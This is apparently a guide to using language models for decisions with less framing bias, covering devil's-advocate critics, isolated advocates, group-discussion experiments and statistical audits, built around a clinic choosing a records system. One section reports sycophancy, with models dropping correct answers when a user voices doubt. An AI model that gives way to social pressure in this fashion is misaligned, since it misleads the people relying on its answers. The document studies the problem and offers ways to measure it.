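A model asked why it may be wrong can easily reply with a list of reservations that would fit almost any decision. Suppose a model recommends that the clinic switch systems, and the manager asks whether the recommendation could be wrong. The model replies: "Yes. Every organization is different, costs can vary, and staff may need time to adapt. Overall, switching still looks like the best choice." None of these points is specific to the clinic, and the manager can't check any of them. The manager may become more confident because the recommendation seems to have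 survived a challenge.

The most relevant objection may also come late. When Hills gave ChatGPT a moral dilemma of a kind that makes models favor inaction, it first answered "could you be wrong?" with a list of better-known biases. It named the preference for inaction only after Hills repeated the question. Hills suggests repeating it until the model runs out of criticisms. But a long enough list will contain the right objection along with many wrong ones, and the manager making the decision still has to tell them apart.

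It is better to ask for two objections, each tied to a fact in the brief and to evidence that would prove it. For example, "The brief doesn't show that the new system is faster, and a timed demonstration would settle it" meets both requirements, unlike "Staff may need time to adapt."

### Giving up a right answer

A follow-up question can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Asking "Are you sure?" shows the model that the user has doubts, and a sycophantic model may respond to those doubts instead of the evidence. In Suttle and Lillis's legal cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way more readily when an opposing argument came as a user's reply, but GPT-5.1 did not.

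Whether a second look helps on average depends on how good the first answers were. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the second look corrects, and a the share of right answers that it abandons. The share of right answers afterwards is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)c,

which is higher than p only if

c/a > p/(1 − p).

Suppose a model reviews its answers, correcting 30% of the wrong ones and abandoning 10% of the right ones. If it was right half the time, its accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. If it was right 80% of the time, its accuracy falls to 78%, because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. For its accuracy to rise from 80%, the rate at which it corrects wrong answers would have to be more than four times the rate at which it abandons right ones, and the required ratio increases with the model's initial accuracy.

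The user can make the request less of a challenge by including it in the first message: "Recommend an option, give the two best reasons against it, then make a final recommendation." The request then can't look like a reaction to the model's answer. However, the model may choose a first answer that is easy to defend against weak objections. The prompt should also allow the model to keep its recommendation, because an instruction to revise suggests that the first answer was wrong.

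### Objections that start from the first answer

The first answer also determines what counts as its opposite. If the model recommends switching all three sites, the obvious opposite is to stay with the current system. A pilot at one site is neither, so it may never come up unless it is in the brief. The objections will probably concern the topics that the first answer raised. If that answer was mostly about speed, the objections may cover whether the new system is faster but not access to records during the move.

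Any slant in the original message also remains when the model looks for objections. The car experts could list objections to a suggested price, but they couldn't forget the price, which still affected their estimates. With a model, the manager can do better by starting a new conversation with the neutral brief and asking for objections there.

An advocate in a separate session has no first answer in its context. In a single conversation, the manager can get some of this benefit by naming the alternatives: "Give the best reason to prefer Stay and the best reason to prefer Pilot."

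### When one conversation is enough

Consider-the-opposite suits decisions that are cheap to reverse, have two clear options, and depend on facts that the user can check. If the clinic's manager is choosing between two label printers for the reception desk, a neutral question and one follow-up should be plenty. The method is also useful for factual claims, where an omitted dispute or a failed replication is easy to look up once the model mentions it. For the printers, the follow-up could be:

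> Suppose your recommendation turned out to be a mistake. Give the two most likely reasons, each based on a fact above or on a specific fact I could look up. Then make a final recommendation. Keep your original recommendation unless one of these reasons is strong enough to change it, and name the fact that decided it.

This wording draws on the pre-mortem, an exercise described by Hills in which people assume a decision has failed and explain why. It adds a limit on the number of objections and permission to keep the first answer. Researchers have not tested this exact prompt, and the model's advice may still depend on how the question is worded. A user can check for this by asking the question in two new sessions, with the options in opposite orders.

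Longer versions lose the advantage of needing few model calls. DeFrame uses four calls, the same number needed to run one advocate for each of the clinic's three options and one judge. If a decision seems to deserve four calls, separate advocates are probably a better use of them, because each option gets a full case and the manager can see where the cases disagree.

Separate sessions also make more sense when a mistake would do a lot of damage, when there are three or more serious options, or when the user has already argued with the model about the answer. They also make more sense when the model changes its recommendation after the follow-up without naming a fact that explains the change. The follow-up has then shown only that the model will give either answer, and asking again in the same conversation is unlikely to settle which one is right.

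## Using a model as devil's advocate for people and groups

After choosing the pilot, the clinic's manager might want someone to challenge the choice before the staff hear about it. A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the favored option, and a model can play this role in a single new session. The manager pastes in the brief, adds "The clinic plans to move one site to the new supplier first," and asks for the strongest honest case against that plan.

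Unlike an advocate in a separate session, a devil's advocate has to be told which option is ahead, so its arguments focus on that option. A critic of the pilot will probably bring up split records and the day without access at the first site. Criticizing the pilot doesn't require mentioning that staying would leave every file slow to open. If the criticism succeeds, the manager learns that the pilot is worse than it seemed, but not whether to stay or switch. This matters less with only two options, because an argument against one is usually an argument for the other.

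A devil's advocate also does little to stop the wording of the first question from affecting the result. Suppose two managers with identical clinics word their questions to a model differently, and one gets a recommendation to switch while the other gets a recommendation to stay. Each then asks for criticism of the recommended plan. If the criticism persuades both managers, the first stays and the second switches, so their decisions still depend on how they worded the first question.

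The method takes only one session, and a group can use it even after its members have settled on a favorite, when they can no longer keep their preferences out of the brief. Whoever sets up the critic has to decide what it should challenge (one person's view, the majority's view, or another AI's recommendation), when it should raise objections, and whether everyone should see them.

### Assigned conflict in human groups

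Management researchers have long compared three ways groups can make decisions. In the consensus method, members discuss freely until they agree. In devil's advocacy, half the group writes a proposal and lists its assumptions, the other half criticizes it, and the first half revises it until both halves accept it. In dialectical inquiry, the second half writes a rival proposal based on opposite assumptions, and the two halves debate which assumptions are sound.

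Dialectical inquiry is the closest human counterpart to isolated-session advocacy because the opposing side has to defend a plan of its own. But the two sides are not isolated, since the second side works from the first side's assumptions.

*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared all three methods. Groups using either conflict method made better recommendations, from better assumptions, than consensus groups did. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together, and readier to accept the decision. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found that middle managers also made better decisions with the conflict methods but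 were less willing to accept those decisions. Lower acceptance matters for the clinic because a pilot depends on the staff at one site making an effort with a new system.

*Uncovering hidden profiles* tested devil's advocacy in teams whose members each held a different clue to the best option. Teams that used it made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more affective conflict (personal friction rather than disagreement about the task).

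The studies disagree about which conflict method is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. Devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, though it took longer. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and experienced managers played a business game, and dialectical inquiry led to the best long-term positions and the most satisfied participants. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, found that devil's advocacy did better than a single expert recommendation that nobody criticized, while dialectical inquiry had no clear advantage.

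This research suggests that organized disagreement leads to better plans than no organized disagreement. It gives little reason to expect a full rival proposal to work better than a good critique, so it doesn't show that separate advocates are more useful than one critic.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

Most human devil's advocates don't believe what they argue, and the people listening usually know it. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) gives the psychologist Charlan Nemeth's account of an experiment on how much this matters. Participants deliberated over how much compensation to award in a legal case, and each learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. In some groups, a third person argued for a high one, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The other people's messages were in fact preprogrammed,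 and the dissenter's arguments were identical in both versions, so any difference in participants' reactions had to come from what they believed about the dissenter.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison the devil's advocate mainly led people to shore up their original view, while sincere dissent did more to make them think in new directions. Their own study measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people came up with. It compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one known to agree with the assigned side, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, including the advocate who agreed with the assigned side.

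In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that real disagreement stimulates other people's thinking, but nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to speak, even if the challenger is wrong.

A model told to object resembles the role-player. It would have argued against staying as readily as against switching, and the manager knows this. Its main advantage over a human in the role is that nobody can punish it for being disagreeable.

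The manager can get something closer to sincere dissent by giving several new sessions the neutral brief, without naming the favorite, and asking which option each would choose. If most of them reject the pilot, their disagreement is informative because they were free to agree. The manager can then ask one of them to explain its choice. Researchers don't appear to have tested whether people respond to this kind of disagreement as they do to a colleague's.

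### Passing a person's dissent through a model

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did the reverse and disguised human dissent as a model's in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They put 96 people in Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions steered the seniors toward a safe option and the junior toward a riskier one, and juniors heard that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation.

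Each group made one decision without AI and one with GPT-4o, which posted a counterargument every eight turns. In half of the 24 groups, the junior could privately send objections to the model, which rephrased them and posted them as its own. The seniors didn't know this was possible.

| Juniors' average rating, 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and private relay |
|---|---|---|---|
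| Overall experience of deciding | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Safety in expressing disagreement | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |

The relay made the juniors feel less safe, although it was meant to protect them. Seniors tended to discount whatever the model posted. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one of them told the researchers. This didn't hurt the junior when the model had written the objection itself, but a junior whose own objection was relayed had to watch the group ignore it and couldn't claim it.

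This fits Nemeth's finding that dissent works better when people know the dissenter believes it. Loss of authorship may not fully explain the result, because the relay also gave juniors more to do and made them wait for the model's turn. Only 12 juniors used each version, and the tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether either version improved decisions. About 80% of the groups' decisions followed the seniors' preference.

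If a receptionist at the clinic thinks the pilot is a mistake, the manager should therefore encourage her to say so under her own name. A model's objections can make her stand out less, but they are a poor substitute for her own. A relay may still be worth considering where someone could lose their job for disagreeing openly.

### Challenging an AI's recommendation

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whom a model should challenge. People in 120 groups of two or three predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw one from a program called RiskComp, discussed the case, and voted.

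The researchers had deliberately given RiskComp a blind spot by leaving Black defendants with few prior crimes out of its training data. On the cases they used, RiskComp was right 37.5% of the time for those defendants and 62.5% for everyone else.

The control groups had no critic. In the other four conditions, GPT-3.5 criticized either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's initial opinion. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or joined the discussion and replied whenever a member argued for the position it was criticizing.

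Only the interactive critic of RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than the control groups, by 0.135 standard deviations on the average task (p = 0.047). Chiang and colleagues interpret this as more appropriate reliance on the AI, meaning that groups got better at following it when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. The evidence for this is thin. The researchers compared four critics with the same control groups, so a result this close to the usual threshold could easily be chance. No critic significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp's wrong predictions. The gain also came mostly from ordinary cases rather than those in RiskComp's blind spot, where groups most needed help.

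Neither critic of the majority had a significant effect on accuracy. Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may not have been persuasive enough to change a majority's mind, or that attacking people's opinions made them less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the interactive critic challenged the majority than when it challenged RiskComp. The direct comparison between the two targets was inconclusive (p = 0.064), so the study is only weak evidence for attacking the machine. But attacking the machine is more comfortable for a group, since nobody has to defend a personal view. If the clinic's staff are discussing a model's recommendation to switch, a critic can attack the recommendation before anyone commits to it.

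### Challenging one person

An individual may get much of the benefit just from considering objections, whoever supplies them. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to redesign a website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, a third of the students just reviewed their work. Another third followed written prompts for thinking about who might object. The rest received eight blunt objections from GPT-4.1, including that elderly residents might not have smartphones.

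Students who faced the model then edited an average of 1.93 of their ideas, compared with 1.60 for those with written prompts and 0.53 for those who reviewed alone. The difference between the model and written-prompt groups was not significant, and both groups reported reconsidering to the same degree. The model raised concerns that neither of the other groups thought of. Nobody independently rated the finished designs, so it is unclear whether the extra editing improved them.

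The students could also tell the model which decisions they considered settled, and 11 of the 15 used this to protect ideas they liked. This is reasonable for a designer who wants to get on with the work, but it defeats the purpose for a decision-maker, because the protected idea may be the one that most needs criticism.

The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organization that studies behavior, tested something milder than a devil's advocate. Its *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports on 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States who answered questions designed to trigger known biases. Some could ask a chatbot that gave direct advice. Others had a "reflective" version, instructed to withhold answers, challenge assumptions, and ask how things would look from the opposite perspective.

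In one question, a taxi driver chooses between a route that makes 15% of drivers late and one that makes 11% late. Participants read that the driver had taken the better route and that the passenger had either caught or missed the flight. Without a chatbot, people were 32 percentage points more likely to choose the worse route next time if the passenger had missed the flight. Direct advice cut this gap to 10 points. The reflective chatbot left it at about 25, which was not a significant improvement. The pattern was similar in the questions testing anchoring and the influence of money already spent on a meeting room.

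When a model can answer a question correctly, explaining the answer seems better than asking probing questions. But direct advice isn't always safe. When people chose between magazine subscriptions, the direct chatbot made them more susceptible to a decoy, an inferior option that makes another look good. Only 65% of participants assigned the reflective chatbot finished the trial, compared with 94% of those with no chatbot, and BIT warns that this difference could have distorted the results.

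None of these experiments involved managers making business decisions with a critic. In *Beyond the Recommender*, Liu, Manson and colleagues (2026) describe a comparison in that setting between an AI that recommends and one that challenges. They expect the challenger to improve decisions by making managers think more thoroughly, but also to demand more mental effort. They have not yet published results.

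### A critic in a group chat

The strongest result for a model in a group discussion comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 138 groups of three strangers had to pick the best of three candidates for a professorship, defined as the one with the most "exceptional" ratings across ten attributes. Every member saw the ratings for four attributes, and each also saw the ratings for two more that the others did not see.

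The researchers arranged the ratings so that candidate A looked best on one member's sheet, B on another's, and C on the third's. Across all ten attributes, A was best, with four exceptional ratings against three each for B and C. A group could work this out only by pooling what its members knew.

In two of the three conditions, GPT-5 followed the chat. After a new message, it scored from 0 to 100 how helpful each of three interventions would be: a summary of the discussion, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's advocate message. If the highest score was above 70, it wrote the corresponding message. Quick agreement without objections raised the score for a devil's advocate message. That message named the emerging favorite and gave reasons for a rival in at most 75 words. The model had access only to what members had written, not to the ratings. It sent its messages either privately to individual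 members or publicly to the whole group.

| | No AI | Private messages | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose correctly | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Privately held facts about A that came up, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Participants who saw a devil's advocate message | none | 56% | 76% |
| Participants who saw a summary | none | 98% | 100% |
| Participants who saw a nudge | none | 22% | 59% |

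The improvement of 24 points is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022 for each AI condition). But a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high in groups with the model. Some of the gain may therefore have come from winning over a last holdout instead of from finding the right candidate. Participants had a reason to seek unanimity, because they earned a bonus only if everyone chose A. In an ordinary meeting, a tool that makes people agree more often could do harm.

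The experiment can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because it was combined with summaries and nudges. Nearly everyone saw a summary, which alone would have helped people count exceptional ratings. Comparing groups that received a devil's advocate message with groups that didn't wouldn't isolate its effect either, because the model tended to send one when a group was agreeing too quickly. The share of participants exposed to the devil's advocate was 20 percentage points higher in the public condition, but the success rate was the same in both conditions. This weakly suggests that the devil's advocate wasn't the main cause of success, though the two conditions also differed in other ways. Measuring its contribution would require a trial that tests each intervention alone.

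Public and private messages worked equally well, but people rated the public assistant significantly higher on seven of eight questions. Some people with private assistants disliked that each member received different messages. Only the groups with public messages revealed significantly more privately held facts about A than groups without AI. A public critic is the better default for a staff meeting, and it lets everyone see whether the model is pushing the group in one direction.

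The clinic's decision somewhat resembles this task. The receptionist knows how staff work around slow files, and the IT consultant may know which records the two systems can exchange. A critic that prompts people to share such facts could help even if its own arguments are mediocre. But the groups in the experiment typically chatted for under eight minutes, their members had no history with each other, and their task had a right answer. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether the model would help coworkers whose decision has no right answer.

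### Ritual, irritation and lost right answers

People soon stop taking a critic seriously if it objects to everything. Chiang and colleagues saw groups start to ignore or mock GPT-3.5 when it repeated itself or kept asking about information nobody had. Newer models probably repeat themselves less, but it still makes more sense to have the critic speak under certain conditions, such as when a group agrees quickly, than on a schedule.

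Ritual criticism can also make people too confident. Some of Han and Martelaro's students felt more confident in their designs because they had been "tested" against the model, although no resident had seen the designs.

Irritation is harder to judge, because a useful critic can be unpleasant. In the reoffending study, the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest and thought less of their teammates' information than the control groups did. In the hiring study, people with and without the model rated the group's discussion and their own workload about the same, and the juniors in Korea liked the AI's counterarguments. A model critic therefore doesn't have to annoy a group, but a manager who drops one because the meeting felt worse may be giving up a useful critic.

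The most serious risk is that the critic persuades people to abandon a right answer. Chiang and colleagues found no significant drop in how often groups followed RiskComp's correct predictions, but a more persuasive model might have caused one. As with asking a model to reconsider its own answer, the risk is greater when the original recommendation is usually right. RiskComp was right on about 56% of the experiment's cases, so a critic would raise accuracy if it led groups to reject wrong predictions at just 1.3 times the rate at which it led them to reject right ones.

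For the pilot, the manager could limit all three costs with this request:

> The clinic plans to pilot the new system at one site. Give the two strongest reasons to reject this plan. For each, state the fact it depends on, how to check that fact, and which other option it favors. If neither reason is strong enough to change the plan, say so.

Asking which other option each reason favors partly makes up for what a critic of one plan leaves out. The staff should write down their own views before reading the reply, then check the two facts. If the critic only repeats the weakness the pilot's own advocate already admitted, the manager has little reason to reopen the decision.

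## Testing whether the method improves decisions

The clinic's manager will find out how the pilot goes, but not how staying or switching would have gone, so one good result can't show that the procedure helped. A team that makes many decisions can learn more by running its old method and the new one on the same questions. It should measure stability and quality separately.

### The two-frame audit

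The audit measures how much a method's recommendations depend on the frame:

1. Collect about 20 real questions, each with a fixed list of options.
2. Write each question twice, with the same facts but opposed frames. For the clinic, one message could include "I'm leaning toward switching, and 80% of the supplier's migrations finish on time." The other could include "I'm leaning toward staying, and 20% of the supplier's migrations finish late."
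3. Put each message through the whole method five times, in new sessions, and record the recommendations.
4. Calculate the flip rate from pairs of runs with different frames, and the same-frame noise from pairs with the same frame.
5. Subtract the noise from the flip rate.

Applying the whole method in step 3 includes writing the neutral brief. If the team wrote one brief and used it for both frames, the two sets of runs would have identical inputs, and the audit would find no framing effect however slanted the brief was. A different person or session should rewrite each message as a brief, without seeing the other message.

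Suppose, with invented numbers, that four of five runs recommend switching when the manager leans toward switching, and one of five does when the manager leans toward staying. The other runs recommend staying. Of the 25 pairs that take one run from each frame, 17 disagree, so the flip rate is 68%. Within each frame, 4 of the 10 pairs disagree, so the noise is 40%. The flip rate exceeds the noise by 28 points.

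Five runs are too few to trust the result for any one question, so the team averages over all of them. With two options, the square root of the excess gives the typical change in a recommendation's probability. For 20 two-option questions, the results might be:

| Method (invented results) | Flip rate | Same-frame noise | Excess | Typical change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages, one session | 38% | 14% | 24 points | 49 points |
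| Neutral brief, one session | 17% | 13% | 4 points | 20 points |
| Neutral brief, isolated advocates | 15% | 12% | 3 points | 17 points |

Here the brief accounts for most of the improvement, and the advocates' further gain of one point could easily be due to chance. To see how uncertain the figures are, the team can draw 20 questions at random from its own list, allowing repeats, recalculate the excess, and do this a thousand times. It should keep all versions of a question together in each draw, because their answers are related.

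Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends testing the measurement before using it. To find out whether further training had changed a model's behavior, Kaplan first compared two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. The team can do the same by running one frame ten times and splitting the runs into two sets of five. The excess should be close to zero, and its variation shows how large a real effect the audit could miss.

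The team should also report separate results for stated opinions, one-sided numbers and missing options, because an overall average can hide a problem. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the score across seven kinds of behavior did not change even though some of the seven had shifted. The team should repeat the audit after changing the model or its reasoning setting, because one of Kaplan's retrained models behaved almost normally with reasoning on and much worse with it off.

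Two additions help explain a high flip rate. *Framing Matters* (2026) includes a plain paraphrase of each question as a baseline. If paraphrases change the recommendation as often as opposed frames do, the model is sensitive to wording in general, and removing the slant won't be enough. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a study of model judges reading noisy text, separately counts verdicts that appear, disappear or reverse. When testing advice, the team can likewise count reversals separately from changes into or out of "uncertain".

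### Planted errors and forecasts

To measure quality, the team needs questions whose answers it can check. It can use past decisions with clear outcomes, documents with planted errors, and forecasts.

A past decision is a suitable test case if its outcome shows the right answer regardless of what the team chose. "Will this supplier deliver by June?" has a right answer, but "Should the clinic switch?" usually doesn't, because nobody saw what the other options would have led to. Someone who doesn't know the outcome should write the brief, using only the information available at the time.

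A team can test how well a method checks facts by planting errors in old briefs or advocates' cases. One person adds the errors and keeps a list, and the team then counts the errors found and the false alarms. The errors should be of several kinds. In Song's first experiment, reviewers in new sessions found 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of the contextual ones, which concerned whether the work suited its setting, so a test with only factual errors would have greatly overstated how well the reviewers did.

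Forecasts are closer to real decisions, because a choice usually depends on what will happen next. The Brier score measures the error of a probability forecast. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one forecast is

(p − y)²,

and a method's score is the average over all its forecasts. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

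Suppose a method gives an 80% chance that the pilot site will move within a day, a 30% chance that the new system will fail in its first month, and a 10% chance that the supplier will raise its price this year. The site moves on time, the system fails, and the price stays the same. The scores are 0.04, 0.49 and 0.01, which average 0.18.

The score rewards honest probabilities. If an event's true probability is r, the expected score for a forecast of p is

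(p − r)² + r(1 − r),

which is lowest when p equals r. The second term is the unavoidable uncertainty, so a method can score badly on hard questions even if its forecasts are as good as possible. For this reason, the team should compare methods only on the same forecasts.

### Outcomes the model already knows

If an event happened before a model's training ended, the model may remember the outcome, and telling it to forget doesn't fully work. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some events had happened before any of the models' training ended, and the others happened afterwards. Without that instruction, the models forecast the earlier events much better, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap.

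Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. About 98% of the reasoning that Li and colleagues checked didn't mention later events, but the forecasts were still better than they should have been. The gap was larger for models trained to reason.

Testing on known outcomes can even make the worse method look better. Without the instruction to forget, asking models for step-by-step reasoning made forecasts worse for events probably covered in their training data and better for events that couldn't have been. A team that tested only on old events would have rejected the reasoning prompt, although it helped for the events that required forecasting.

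A model's faint memory of an outcome is enough to distort its forecasting score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a memory as pulling a forecast partway toward the true outcome. Suppose that, without any memory of the outcome, a model would give 60% to an event that happened, and a vague memory of a news story moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%. Its Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.04, a 75% reduction in error.

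Comparing a model's scores on questions resolved before and after its training cutoff doesn't show whether it memorized the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie tested five models on questions resolved after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the older of these questions. The models could not have memorized those outcomes, but they had more information about the period just before the older ones.

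The choice of questions can also give away answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that people who write questions from later news will write fewer about companies that have since shut down, so a question about a company's future suggests that it survived. Web searches limited to earlier dates can still return pages that are relevant only because of what happened later.

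A team's private decisions are less likely to be in the training data, but stored memory must still be off. The safest test uses events that haven't happened yet. The clinic could record both methods' forecasts for the next three months and score them when the results arrive.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, ran a similar comparison on 202 questions published after the models' training cutoffs. Three models made separate forecasts, read each other's reasoning and forecast again. When the three models were different and had the same information, their error on a related score fell by 4% (p = 0.017), but three copies of one model did not improve. The researchers tested four arrangements without correcting for the number of tests. A simple correction would raise that p-value to about 0.07, so the improvement is promising but uncertain.

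### Six more right answers out of 60

Suppose the team tries both methods on 60 questions with known answers. The old method gets 36 right and the new one gets 42. These invented results look like a clear improvement, from 60% to 70%, until the team compares the answers question by question:

| | New method right | New method wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old method right | 28 | 8 |
| Old method wrong | 14 | 10 |

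The methods did equally well on 38 questions, so only the other 22 can show which is better. The new method improved 14 answers and worsened 8. If the methods were equally good, each of those 22 changes would be equally likely to favor either one.

The exact McNemar test calculates how often 22 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 8. It adds up the probabilities of 0 to 8 heads, then doubles the sum to include splits in the other direction:

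p = 2 × [C(22,0) + C(22,1) + … + C(22,8)] / 2²² = 2 × 600,370 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.29,

where C(22,k) is the number of ways to get k heads. Two equally good methods would therefore produce a split this uneven about 29% of the time. A rough 95% confidence interval for the new method's advantage runs from −5 to +25 percentage points. The new method may be much better, or slightly worse.

The exact test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split, here C(22,8)/2²², from the exact p-value. That gives 0.21, which is still weak evidence. In one of their medical examples, the exact test gives 0.070 and the mid-p test gives 0.039, so the team should choose its test before seeing the results.

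With 22 changed answers, the split would have to be at least 17 to 5 for the exact test to give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. Alternatively, the team could use more questions. If the new method really improves 14 answers in 60 and worsens 8, a standard calculation gives about 285 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Repeated answers can reduce that number. Some of the 22 changes may be noise. The team can check this by running the old method twice and counting how many answers switch between right and wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates the effect of averaging repeated answers on a programming test with 164 questions. Comparing two models question by question, with one answer each, could detect a difference of about 8 percentage points. Averaging many answers to each question would lower this to between 2 and 4 points.

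If the team asks each question several times, it compares the share of correct answers on each question, so it needs a paired test for averages instead of McNemar's test. Repetition also can't make up for an unrepresentative set of questions. The team would learn little about hiring from sixty questions about suppliers, however many times it ran them.

People can't judge the same question afresh with a second method, because they remember it. If colleagues judge the cases, two people should take each question, one using each method, and a coin toss should decide who uses which. They should also swap methods often enough that one person's better judgment doesn't make a method look better.

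### Comparisons at equal computation

Beating the original slanted message wouldn't show that separate advocates help, because the brief alone might explain the gain. A fair test therefore gives the same brief to three simpler methods:

- One session answers the neutral question. If isolated advocates do no better, arguing for each option added nothing.
- One session writes the case for every option, with the same word limits and judge as the isolated advocates. This comparison isolates the effect of separating them.
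- Several sessions answer the neutral question independently, using at least as much computation in total, and the most common answer wins. If this does as well, the gain may come from the extra computation.

The last comparison has overturned many apparent successes. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reexamined nine studies of systems in which several model sessions communicate. In 123 comparisons, such a system beat a single answer and was also tested against repeated answers without communication. Its advantage disappeared against the repeated answers in 53 of them. Most of those 53 advantages over a single answer were small enough to be noise, and six of the nine studies were skeptical audits, so the proportion may be lower elsewhere.

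*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found the same pattern with small models. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three tests, but did no better than a vote among nine answers from independent sessions. The debaters wrote about as much text as the nine sessions, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) in total because the debaters reread one another's messages.

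Counting calls can therefore be misleading. Suppose the clinic's brief is 150 words long and each case, answer or score sheet is 100 words. Three advocates each read the brief and write a case, for a total of 750 words. Two judges each read the brief and all three cases and write a score sheet, for another 1,100 words. A neutral run reads the brief and writes one answer, for 250 words, so the five calls process as much text as 7.4 neutral runs.

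Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, a claimed gain must be tested against a baseline that uses at least as much computation, so the team should compare the advocates with eight neutral runs. If a baseline that uses less computation does just as well, that already rules out a gain. The team should measure computation from the provider's token records, which include instructions and hidden reasoning.

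A single longer answer is another useful baseline. Bertalanič and Fortuna told one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to work carefully, try several approaches and verify its answer. On questions about academic subjects, it was right 66.7% of the time using 619 tokens, while debate was right 60.7% of the time using 17,401. But on difficult arithmetic, debate was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 43.5% for the single copy.

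None of these studies gave each session an option to defend, so their results may not carry over to isolated advocates. They do show that a team can't credit an improvement to the arrangement of sessions until it has tested a simpler use of the same amount of computation. If the method includes a model critic, the team should also check that the critic finds errors the judge misses, as Elasky and colleagues advise.

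### Calls and reading time

The following estimates are for a three-option decision. They assume 100 words for each answer, case, critique or score sheet, 50 words for each reply, and a reading speed of 200 words a minute. They exclude the time needed to write the brief, which all the methods require.

| Method | Model calls | Words to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral question | 1 | 100 | 30 seconds |
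| Eight neutral runs and a vote, reading one winning answer | 8 | 100 | 30 seconds |
| Consider-the-opposite, with a follow-up | 2 | 200 | 1 minute |
| Recommendation and devil's advocate | 2 | 200 | 1 minute |
| One session arguing for every option | 1 | 300 | 1.5 minutes |
| Isolated advocates, judged by a person | 3 | 300 | 1.5 minutes |
| Isolated advocates and one independent critique | 4 | 400 | 2 minutes |
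| Isolated advocates and one round of replies | 6 | 450 | 2.25 minutes |
| Isolated advocates and two model score sheets | 5 | 500 | 2.5 minutes |

Checking facts takes far longer than reading. If each 100-word case contains two claims that take five minutes each to check, checking three cases takes half an hour, 20 times as long as reading them. Checking one neutral answer with two such claims would take ten minutes.

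On these assumptions, isolated advocates take the manager about 21 minutes longer than one neutral question. If they raised the chance of a right decision by five percentage points, they would save time on average whenever a wrong decision wastes more than 21/0.05 = 420 minutes, or seven hours, of work. The clinic would lose much more than that to a bad records system, but probably less to a bad label printer. The five points are a guess, which the team can replace with its own test results.

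### Choosing a method

In the table below, "experiments" means that studies of similar tasks support the method, and "judgment" means that no study has tested the recommendation directly. The boundaries between low and high stakes are always a matter of judgment.

| Stakes | Can anyone check the answer or facts? | Time available | Method | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | A minute | One neutral question | Experiments for the neutral wording; judgment that it is enough |
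| Low or medium, easy to reverse | Facts are easy to check | A few minutes | Neutral question, then two specific objections | Judgment |
| Any, with one right answer | Possible but slow | A few minutes | Several neutral runs and a vote | Experiments |
| Medium or high, with a proposed technical solution | Yes, with some work | Half an hour | One independent critique from a tested critic | Experiments on programming and puzzles |
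| High, with several options | Some facts | An hour or more | Isolated advocates and a human judge | Judgment; experiments support the brief and swapping the order of the cases |
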